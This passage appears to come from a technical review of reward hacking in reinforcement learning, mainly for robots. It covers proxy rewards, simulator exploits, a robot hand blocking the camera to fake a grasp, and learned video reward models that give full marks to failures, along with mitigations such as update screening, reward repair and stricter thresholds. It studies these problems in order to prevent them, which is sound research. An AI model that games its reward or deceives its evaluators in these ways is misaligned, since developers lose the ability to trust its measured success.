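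Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every reversal, however small or unlikely to come up in training. It also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a poor proxy return and an excellent true return can make a proxy hackable, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. As they put it, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return. Training may find these early, which would lead designers to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

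They suggest relaxing the definition by ignoring differences in true return below some threshold, or by weighting each reversal by the chance that training encounters it. The first would require knowing how much loss is acceptable, and the second would require knowing how training moves through the space of policies. Without that knowledge, they advise limiting which policies the robot can learn or how hard training optimises, and validating the result before deployment.

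### More capable policies and sudden drops

Pan and colleagues measured how the true reward changed as policies optimising each of the nine misspecified proxies mentioned earlier became more capable. In a traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of autonomous cars that share a highway with simulated human drivers. In an epidemic simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it doses insulin, and in the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane. None of the four environments contains a physical robot, though the simulated cars are the closest to one.

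| Environment and true reward | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes and little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed in place of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
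| Epidemic: health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | – |
| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid: points and smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes: low cost of treatment | Rewards low health risk in place of low cost | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the network by two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and often less true reward. With four of the proxies, the true reward dropped abruptly at some network size, and the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively at the same size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

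The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous cars into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 100 km/h and one is waiting to merge. If merging slows everyone to 90 km/h, the average is 90. If the waiting car never moves, the average is 19 × 100 / 20 = 95, but its passengers never arrive, so the average commute becomes much longer. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little warning that larger networks would stop them on the ramp.

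Some of the other losses are more debatable. In the epidemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This scored badly on the true reward because strict rules are politically damaging when there is no visible illness. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, so the larger network scored worse because it used more insulin, even though it lowered the patient's health risk and many patients would prefer its policy.

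Network size was only one measure of capability. In the traffic simulator, more precise control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect. Neither result is strictly reward hacking, because the proxy return did not rise. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists this proxy as harmless, so a test that varies only network size can miss a problem that appears with more training.

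Checking how well a proxy correlates with the true reward can miss a harmful proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 rollouts, once early in training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. It was usually lower the second time, but still strongly positive. Only the proxy that rewarded average speed on the merging highway had a negative correlation, so the other harmful proxies would have looked reasonable on this test. The correlation is still somewhat informative, because the most closely correlated proxies showed no hacking and the negatively correlated one showed the most.

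They also tested whether a detector can find bad policies without access to the true reward. The detector measures how far a new policy's action probabilities are from those of a trusted policy, which people have already judged acceptable. A useful detector should usually give a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, and guessing would do this half the time. Each of the three detectors in the main comparison did so less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks. On the epidemic task, their results ranged from 45% to 88%. These percentages are rough because each task contained only 10 to 23 policies. A basic difficulty with this approach is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

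The networks in this study were very small by current standards. The trusted policies, for example, had hidden layers of 4 to 96 units. The sizes at which the true reward dropped therefore cannot be used to predict the size at which robot policies with billions of parameters might change their behaviour.

### Exploiting the simulator or the sensor

In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded surviving and shooting little. Some policies earned this reward by exploiting a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so the plane survived without firing a shot.

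In the game CoastRunners, a racing boat circled to hit the same targets repeatedly, which did not depend on a software bug. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, several of which involve simulated bodies. In one, two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine that robotics researchers also use. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the space, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp through the outer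 wall at a certain angle so that the seekers could not use it.

A physical robot standing on a box could not move it in this way, so a policy that relied on the trick would fail outside the simulator. The failure would be inconvenient, but the developers would notice it. The same applies to simulators that are neural networks. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which a controller trained inside a learned model of the game Doom found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made their fireballs disappear. Such a policy would usually fail in the real game, which does not work that way.

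In another case, researchers trained a simulated humanoid without the height limit that usually ends a rollout when the robot's torso drops too low. The limit is there because little can be learned from a robot thrashing on the floor, but the researchers removed it to see what other ways of moving their algorithm would find. They were looking for gaits with every possible proportion of foot contact and assumed that zero was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and used its hips to slide forward, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. This was arguably a success, since the researchers wanted variety. A team that wanted a walking robot would call it a failure and would learn that the height limit had been part of the task description.

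Only one of these cases used physical hardware, and it involved a circuit instead of a robot. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit board to produce a steady 25 kHz signal, without the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The algorithm found a configuration with an almost perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond measuring period to earn the score. Unlike the box trick, this exploit would not have appeared in a simulator that did not model the other computers.

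Dharna and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection shows the variety of exploits without indicating how common they are.

### Loopholes planted in simulated robots

Researchers can deliberately add a loophole for controlled tests. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added a bonus to the training reward, but not to the true reward, in three standard MuJoCo tasks.

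The first task uses a simulated arm that should move its tip to a target. The normal reward is never positive, because it only penalises distance from the target and joint effort. The researchers added a one-time bonus of 50 for keeping the tip inside a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps, as if the arm were holding down a button that changed its reward. Random movement almost never earns this bonus, but the target's position changes between rollouts and sometimes falls inside the region. When it did, the standard learning algorithm consistently discovered the bonus, and the arm learned to reach for the button.

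The other two tasks imitate faulty sensors. Hard footfalls can saturate a legged robot's accelerometers and make it appear faster than it is. The second task simulates this by giving a walking robot a bonus of ten times its contact force whenever that force exceeds 400 and its forward speed exceeds 3.5, so a single qualifying step earns more than 4,000 points. The standard algorithm ended with worse true performance when trained with this bonus than without it, possibly because running with such force is too unstable to learn well. In the third task, a running robot earns a bonus for lowering its front end close to the ground at high speed, which imitates an optical sensor that overestimates speed at close range.

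These tests show that ordinary training can find a loophole that random exploration almost never reaches. The researchers added the loopholes themselves, so the tests cannot measure how often real robots have them.

### Checking an update before learning from it

One way to limit optimisation is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted one, πref. Training then maximises

J_proxy(π) − λD(π, πref),

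where D measures how differently the two policies behave and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the policy can still hack the reward, and if it is too large, the policy cannot improve on πref. Opryshko and colleagues looked for values of λ between these extremes in four small grid worlds. A suitable value had to rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the trusted policy and one that hacked the proxy. They tried four versions of the comparison with ten training runs each. In one grid world, no run had a suitable λ under any version, and in only one of the four did any version work for all ten runs.

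Their own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, screens individual experiences instead. The robot learns from a store of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It also trains a reward model that predicts the reward, and a value function Q that estimates future return. When a new transition brings a reward that differs clearly from the prediction, the method does the following:

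1. It copies the current networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the rollout.

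The score of a rollout of n steps is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where each r̂ is a predicted reward and the last term estimates what would follow. For the arm, suppose a target happens to lie inside the button region and the bonus of 50 arrives. The copy that trains on this transition learns to hold the tip there even when the target is elsewhere. The current reward model learned first from random movement and then from the transitions that the method has kept. If none of these contained the bonus, the model still predicts reward from distance and effort. It therefore gives this behaviour a low score, and the method rejects the transition.

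The copies need enough training. A variant that compared policies before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes the policy, and by the time a change becomes visible, the reward model and value function have already learned to score it highly.

Opryshko and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Write Ĵ for the estimated score, and suppose it is never more than ε away from the true return. If the method accepts a transition, then

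J_true(with) ≥ Ĵ(with) − ε ≥ Ĵ(without) − ε ≥ J_true(without) − 2ε.

Accepting the transition can therefore lower the true reward by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The assumption behind this bound is hard to check, because ε measures the distance from a true reward that the robot never observes.

Averaged over ten runs, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward in the three robot tasks and four grid worlds, while the standard algorithms hacked the proxy. The extra comparisons made training 1.8 times slower for the arm, 3.0 times slower for the walking robot and 4.2 times slower for the running one. The method also needs initial data without hacking. Random movement was enough in the robot tasks, but the grid worlds required a separate version with the loophole removed. In the grid world where the researchers varied the amount of initial training, the method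 did no better than the standard algorithm when they left that training out.

A simpler method, which froze the reward model after the initial data and trained on its predictions without screening any transitions, did nearly as well. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. Screening helped most clearly in a grid world where the shortest path crosses a cell that deducts points only while a supervisor is present. There the frozen reward model led to hacking, and the full method did not. The evidence for screening therefore comes mainly from grid worlds. On a physical robot, the full method would also need a good predictive model to run the comparisons. The robot experiments used the simulator itself, and Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned model only in a simple box-moving grid world.

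Another acknowledged limit of the method is that it protects whatever the reward model currently values, so it would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat if the reward model had already learned to value the targets. For the same reason, the method would probably fail to catch the bonus for approaching a drawer handle, which a robot that moves at random earns immediately. Such mistakes have to be corrected in the reward.

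### Repairing the proxy from preferences

In Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the designer's proxy stays in place and the system learns a correction to it:

r_repaired = r_proxy + g.

The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the system trains a policy on the repaired reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Someone then says which of two rollouts is better, one from each policy. The system assumes that people prefer a rollout τ₁ to a rollout τ₂ with probability

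P(τ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)])),

where R is the return. A difference of 2.2 in return, for example, means that the better rollout wins about 90% of the time. The system adjusts g to make the stated preferences likely, and the next round begins.

Many corrections would fit the same preferences. Suppose the proxy is the approach-only drawer bonus, the trained robot waves its gripper in front of the handle, and the reference policy opens the drawer. Raising the reward for opening the drawer or lowering the reward for waving would both satisfy a preference for the open drawer. Two extra terms in the training objective determine which correction the system learns. One keeps the correction g close to zero on both rollouts when the proxy already ranks them correctly. The other keeps g close to zero on the preferred rollout when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, so that most of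 the correction lowers the reward of the worse rollout. The reasoning is that a hacked proxy usually rewards bad behaviour too much.

In a grid world where the robot should water every tomato, training without these terms gave high reward to the states the reference policy had visited. The reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes, and the new policy returned to those and stopped exploring the rest.

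Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, on this grid world and on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators. In the diabetes task they used health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy in all four environments. The competing methods included learning a reward from preferences alone and penalising distance from the reference policy. After the first round of preferences, none of them did significantly better than Preference-Based Reward Repair in any environment. In every environment except traffic, Preference-Based Reward Repair was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round.

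The method's main drawback is the number of comparisons it needs. Each round used 361 in the grid world and the traffic simulator, 1,521 in the diabetes simulator and 6,241 in the epidemic simulator. At half a minute each, the largest batch would take a person about 52 hours, and the system also has to train a new policy every round. The researchers generated all the answers from the true reward using the formula above, rather than asking people. Performance in the grid world got worse when they doubled the noise, which would, for example, cut a pair's chance of a correct answer from 90% to 75%. The method also failed there when they replaced the designer's proxy with a random network, so it needs a proxy that contains some useful information about the task.

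More optimisation can also undo the repair. When the researchers trained new policies for longer on the repaired rewards, the traffic and epidemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the diabetes policy eventually deteriorated. They recommend training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair were trained.

None of these four environments involves a robot arm. The closest evidence comes from a similar method by Cao and colleagues, also from 2025, which uses preferences to learn a correction to a proxy. It improved results on robotic manipulation tasks. The method did poorly in the tomato grid world, where the policy trained on the proxy went straight to a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered. All the preference comparisons then came from the same part of the grid, and the reward for watering the other tomatoes never improved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues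 suspect that the method works for manipulation because the proxies there already lead the robot part of the way to the goal.

They also prove a result using Skalse and colleagues' definition. Suppose the preferences contain no errors and reflect how far each rollout falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the system compares every possible pair of rollouts from the trained and reference policies. If the trained policy then stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy, and the repaired reward is unhackable over those two policies. This is much weaker than being unhackable over all policies, which would require a reward equivalent to the true one. The trained policy may also stop improving before it reaches the best behaviour. Once it beats the reference policy and the repaired reward is also higher for it, further comparisons between the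 two provide little basis for changing the reward again.

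## Rewards learned from human judgement or from video

Preference-Based Reward Repair needs a hand-written reward to correct, and for many household tasks nobody can write a usable one. No sensor can measure whether a towel is neatly folded, for example. Designers can instead train a network to produce the whole reward, either from people's choices between clips of behaviour or from videos of robots at work. They no longer have to specify every term and weight, but the proxy reward is now a network whose mistakes nobody can find by reading its code.

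### From choices to a reward

Suppose the environment supplies no reward, but a person can watch two short clips of a robot and choose the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained deep networks on such choices. The network assigns a reward r̂ to each observation and action, and R̂ is the sum of these rewards over a clip. The probability of a choice then follows the formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used for their simulated answers. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model and have used it since the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons. An equivalent form is

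P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)).

Training minimises −log P for the clip the person chose, averaged over all the recorded choices. Suppose the network gives R̂₁ = 1.0 to a clip in which the gripper lifts a cup and R̂₂ = 1.5 to one in which it knocks the cup over, and the person prefers the first. The formula gives that choice a probability of only 0.38. The next training step raises R̂₁ and lowers R̂₂ in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Once R̂₁ exceeds R̂₂ by 3, the probability is 0.95 and this factor has fallen to 0.05. Although the person judges only whole clips, the trained network supplies a reward at every step.

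Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so human comparisons of such clips cannot determine that constant. The constant matters if rollouts vary in length, because a large positive one rewards the robot for taking longer.

According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), human feedback can amount to as little as 1% of the number of actions the robot takes. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. This finds mistakes that only some of the networks make, but it does not help with mistakes they all share, such as those learned from errors in the same human answers.

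### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from video. Instead of grasping the object, the robot learned to hold its hand in front of it, blocking the camera's view. In a flat image, this can look much the same as a real grasp.

The evaluators themselves misjudged what they saw, so the reward model may have learned their preferences accurately and still rewarded the wrong behaviour. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have strengthened the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

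### How a small average error can cost the whole task

A reward model can also be wrong when every label is right, because it has to score behaviour that its training data hardly cover. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) compares a reward model's average error on its data with the regret of the policy trained with that model, meaning how far the policy's true return falls below that of the best policy.

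Suppose a reward model is meant to give a rollout 1 if the hand holds the object at the end and 0 otherwise. In 999 of every 1,000 rollouts in its data, the robot makes an ordinary attempt to grasp the object, and the model scores these correctly. In the remaining rollout, the hand hides the object without holding it, and the model gives 1 instead of 0. The average error is 0.001, and a test on new rollouts from the same source would give about the same figure.

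| Policy | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary grasping, which succeeds in 80% of attempts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always hides the object | 1 | 0 |

Training against the reward model favours hiding the object. The resulting regret is 0.8, the maximum possible. The model's average error was small only because hiding the object was rare in the data, and optimisation makes it common.

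Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. In the example, hiding the object beats the best ordinary policy only if the model scores it more than 0.8 too high, which adds at least 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 to the average error. A model with an average error below 0.0008 would therefore be safe. But if one rollout in a million showed the hidden object, the error would have to be below 0.0000008. For any fixed error threshold, some realistic data distribution allows a model to meet the threshold and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a trusted one.

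Designers can respond by collecting more examples of the behaviours that optimisation is likely to find, or by limiting how far the policy moves from the data. The robot reward models of 2026 use both methods to some extent.

### Reward models that watch robots

Collecting new human comparisons for every task is slow, so several groups have trained general reward models that take an instruction and a video as input. These models are built on a vision-language model, usually one of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models.

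RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores the video of a whole rollout against the instruction, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers chose five levels after an experiment with three simulated tasks. In that experiment, policies learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the simulator's own success signal, but much more slowly from a learned yes-or-no judgement.

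Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Nearly all of them show success, which teaches a reward model little about failure. The researchers therefore created examples of failure by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short to show unfinished attempts. Real failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people had scored attempts by various robot policies. The final training set had 45,072 examples.

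The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.665 levels on 2,831 test examples that people had checked. The same Qwen model without this training was off by 0.892, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.906. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini from August 2025, came close to RoboReward with 0.691. The newer GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did worse than GPT-5 mini, with an error of 0.887. RoboReward's accuracy depended heavily on the robot and the scene. Its average error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

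Models with the same average error can differ in how dangerous their errors are. A model could reach an average of about 0.665 by being one level off on two rollouts in three. It could also reach that average by scoring five rollouts in six correctly and giving the sixth a 5 instead of a 1, which would be far worse to train against. The average still has some practical value. In the simulated tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. Fluri and colleagues' result doesn't rule out such a correlation, but it means that a low average error does not guarantee that a particular model is safe.

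*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes an instruction and a video and estimates, for every frame, progress on the task from 0 to 1 and whether the task is complete. Given two videos, the model also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better. Its training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, with some videos of people and a substantial number of failures.

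In a successful demonstration, the training target for progress is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the middle frame gets 0.5. This rule doesn't work for a failed attempt, in which the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and start again. To avoid labelling such attempts, Liang and colleagues pair a failure with a success on the same task and train the model to prefer the success. Other comparisons pair a video with one of a different task, or with a copy of itself in which part of the footage runs backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

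To test its accuracy, Robometer was given 976 new videos from three institutions and had to rank failed, partly successful and successful rollouts of the same task. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 in the paper's results table, but the text gives 0.66. Without ties, 0.64 would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50, perhaps partly because its five-level scale produces many ties, which count as neither right nor wrong.

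### Full marks for failure

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe three rollouts on a physical arm that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored wrongly. In one, the gripper slipped to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the drawer opened, but the model gave it only 2. In the third, the arm was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but only held it above the towel, and the model again gave 5.

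The researchers asked the model to describe the videos. It identified the drawer, the handle and even the label on a can in the background, but for the failed attempt it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box. The researchers suspect that, with incomplete visual evidence, it described how such an action usually goes. Three chosen examples are not enough to tell how often this happens. With this model's scores as the reward, a policy for moving the monkey improved from 5% to only 10% success, compared with 75% when a person gave the reward.

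When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to train a physical arm, it frequently gave the highest score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. The score also determined when an attempt was over, so these errors ended attempts too early.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tracked such errors throughout training. Their simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, an ordinary Qwen3-VL model received the video so far and was meant to output 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

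Among clips cut from successful demonstrations, the model output 1 for 5.3% of those showing the task unfinished but only 0.6% of those showing it finished. A clip of the unfinished task was therefore about nine times as likely to earn the reward. A policy trained on these outputs had far more to gain from finding unfinished states that the model rewarded than from putting the nut on the peg.

### Failures, better instructions and stricter thresholds

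Training on failures has the best-documented effect. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the smaller RoboReward model without either the altered instructions or the shortened videos, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. With only the altered instructions, the error was 1.075. RoboArena's real failures were not enough by themselves, probably because they all come from one type of robot.

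Liang and colleagues tested the same idea on Robometer:

| Training of Robometer | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in demonstrations only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed rollouts added as well | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes. A model trained only on demonstrations can give scores that rise smoothly through every successful video, yet give failures almost the same final score as successes. Testing a reward model only on successful videos would therefore miss the problem. Even after the full training, the average gap between successes and failures was only about a third of the scale, and the researchers warn that Robometer may not recognise rare or subtle failures. Like the evaluators in 2017, it has only camera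 images, so it cannot measure contact force or how firmly the gripper holds something.

Gumbsch and colleagues left the model unchanged and improved the instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at every possible step and labels each clip as finished or unfinished. A second vision-language model sees some of the clips that the first one judged wrongly and rewrites the instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it raises

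(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The researchers chose a small weight because they judged that false rewards do more harm than missed successes. With this weight, an instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so they ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted, before | After | Finished clips accepted, before | After |
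|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg (MetaWorld) | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg (RoboMimic) | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

Training with the new instructions raised policies' success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks in the MetaWorld benchmark, where RoboReward led to no meaningful success. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as when training with a hand-written success test.

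The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they were measured on the same clips the method used to tune the instruction. All of those clips come from successful demonstrations, so even the unfinished ones show a robot on its way to success, and none shows a robot hiding the object. Some of the new instructions depend on odd details. One describes a blue stick as red, and another requires a green dot near the coffee machine's spout. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

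A simpler safeguard is a stricter threshold for judging a rollout successful. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved a vision-language-action model by letting it practise inside a learned video simulator. A reward model judged which simulated rollouts had succeeded, and the policy learned to imitate those. When asked for a yes or no on 40 rollouts that people had labelled, the reward model accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the rollouts it accepted were failures.

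The researchers then accepted a rollout only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced the number of failures it accepted. A higher threshold will usually reject some real successes too. This matters little in a simulator, which can produce hundreds more rollouts, but it would matter more on a physical robot. The threshold also cannot remove mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

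### Gains on physical robots

Despite these errors, learned rewards have improved physical robots considerably.

| Source of the reward | Task | Success before | Success after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with a person's reward |
| RoboReward | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with a person's reward |
| Robometer | One-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
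| Robometer | Two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% with RoboReward |
| VLAW's reward model, with people judging the real rollouts | Average of five tasks | 46.0% | 86.8% | 75.2% without simulated rollouts |

The RoboReward and Robometer figures come from 20 trials each, so differences of 10 points are weak evidence, but most of the gains are much larger. The VLAW figures come from 50 trials per task. People judged the real rollouts in that experiment, so the learned reward contributed at most the last 11.6 points of the gain.

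A reward model can apparently help even when its scores are poor. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a model to estimate progress in steps of 0.1, using the order of frames in videos from 24 sources. Its average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels, answering 0.5 every time would have given a lower error, about 0.27. Yet policies trained on the model's scores improved on held-out simulated tasks, and imitation weighted by those scores beat ordinary imitation on all four physical tasks tested. Unlike a constant answer, a noisy score can contain a little information about which frame is better, and that may be enough to improve a policy that is already fairly good.

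The training methods probably also protected these robots from some of the errors in their rewards. In the first four rows of the table, the algorithm did not change the pretrained policy's network and learned only which noise to feed into it. The robot could therefore choose among actions the policy could already produce, but could not easily learn new ones. VLAW's policy imitated accepted rollouts for two rounds and received no extra reward for exaggerating the features that had led the reward model to score them highly. Neither restriction helps if the pretrained policy already makes a mistake that the reward model fails to detect. Moving the wrong object can be such a mistake. RoboReward often rewarded it, whereas the arm that Liang and colleagues trained with Robometer learned to avoid it. But Robometer can also fail to detect it, since it scored Luo and colleagues' upper-drawer rollout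 as highly as one that opened the middle drawer.

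## How a robot's success rate can rise while it learns to act on the wrong object

A reward model that confuses two drawers can still help a robot open the right one more often. Luo and colleagues trained policies with the reward model Robometer and found that task success rose, but so did wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object other than the one named and the requested task fails. Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training, but neither check revealed the problem.

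### The drawer task and the stacking task

In the drawer task used as the example so far, a rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. The upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer does not open that far and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The remaining rollouts are "other failures", and in most of them the robot makes little progress on anything. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward model does not receive.

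In the stacking task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, lies nearby and is either blue or nearly the same red. A wrong-object failure here means the robot stacks the decoy.

### Diffusion policies

The robots in both tasks used diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed in *Diffusion Policy* to handle demonstrations that solve a task in several ways. To push a block from below, for example, an arm can go round it on the left or the right. A network that outputs the average of the demonstrated actions may drive the arm straight into the block.

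A diffusion policy instead starts with a chunk of random numbers and gradually turns it into a chunk of actions. At each step k, a network ε receives the camera images o and the current chunk Aₖ, and estimates how much of the chunk is noise. The policy subtracts part of that estimate, adds a little new noise z, and repeats:

Aₖ₋₁ = a(Aₖ − b·ε(o, Aₖ, k) + z).

A fixed schedule sets a, b and the size of z. The robot carries out the first few actions of the finished chunk A₀, then the policy computes a new chunk from new images. To train the network, the algorithm adds known noise n to a demonstrated chunk A and adjusts the parameters until ε(o, A + n, k) is close to n.

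The random numbers partly determine which behaviour the policy produces. Chi and colleagues found that their policy learned to go round the block on either side and kept to one side within each rollout. A drawer policy can likewise learn both to pull the middle drawer and to pull the upper one, and further training can change how often it does each.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more probable, but a diffusion policy has no simple formula for the probability of a finished chunk of actions. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step draws its result from a normal distribution whose mean the network sets, so the result's probability is easy to calculate. Luo and colleagues used this method with five denoising steps per chunk. The algorithm they used, proximal policy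 optimisation (PPO), limits how far a single update can change these probabilities.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Robometer processed eight frames of each rollout, and the reward was its estimate, at the last frame, of the probability that the task was complete. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained other copies of the same initial policy in the same way, but with a completion reward equal to the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 millimetres, up to a maximum of 1. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and produced wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

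| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success, change in points | Wrong-object failures, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Completion, measured by the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five completion runs. The two groups differed only in their reward, so the reward must account for the 9.2-point gap between them (95% interval roughly 5 to 13). Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

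Training with Robometer raised both the success rate and the Robometer score above the initial policy's, so the result looks like reward hacking only in comparison with the completion-trained policies. Over eight runs with each reward, the Robometer-trained policies scored 0.056 higher on Robometer than the completion-trained ones but succeeded 4.5 points less often. The proxy and the success rate therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

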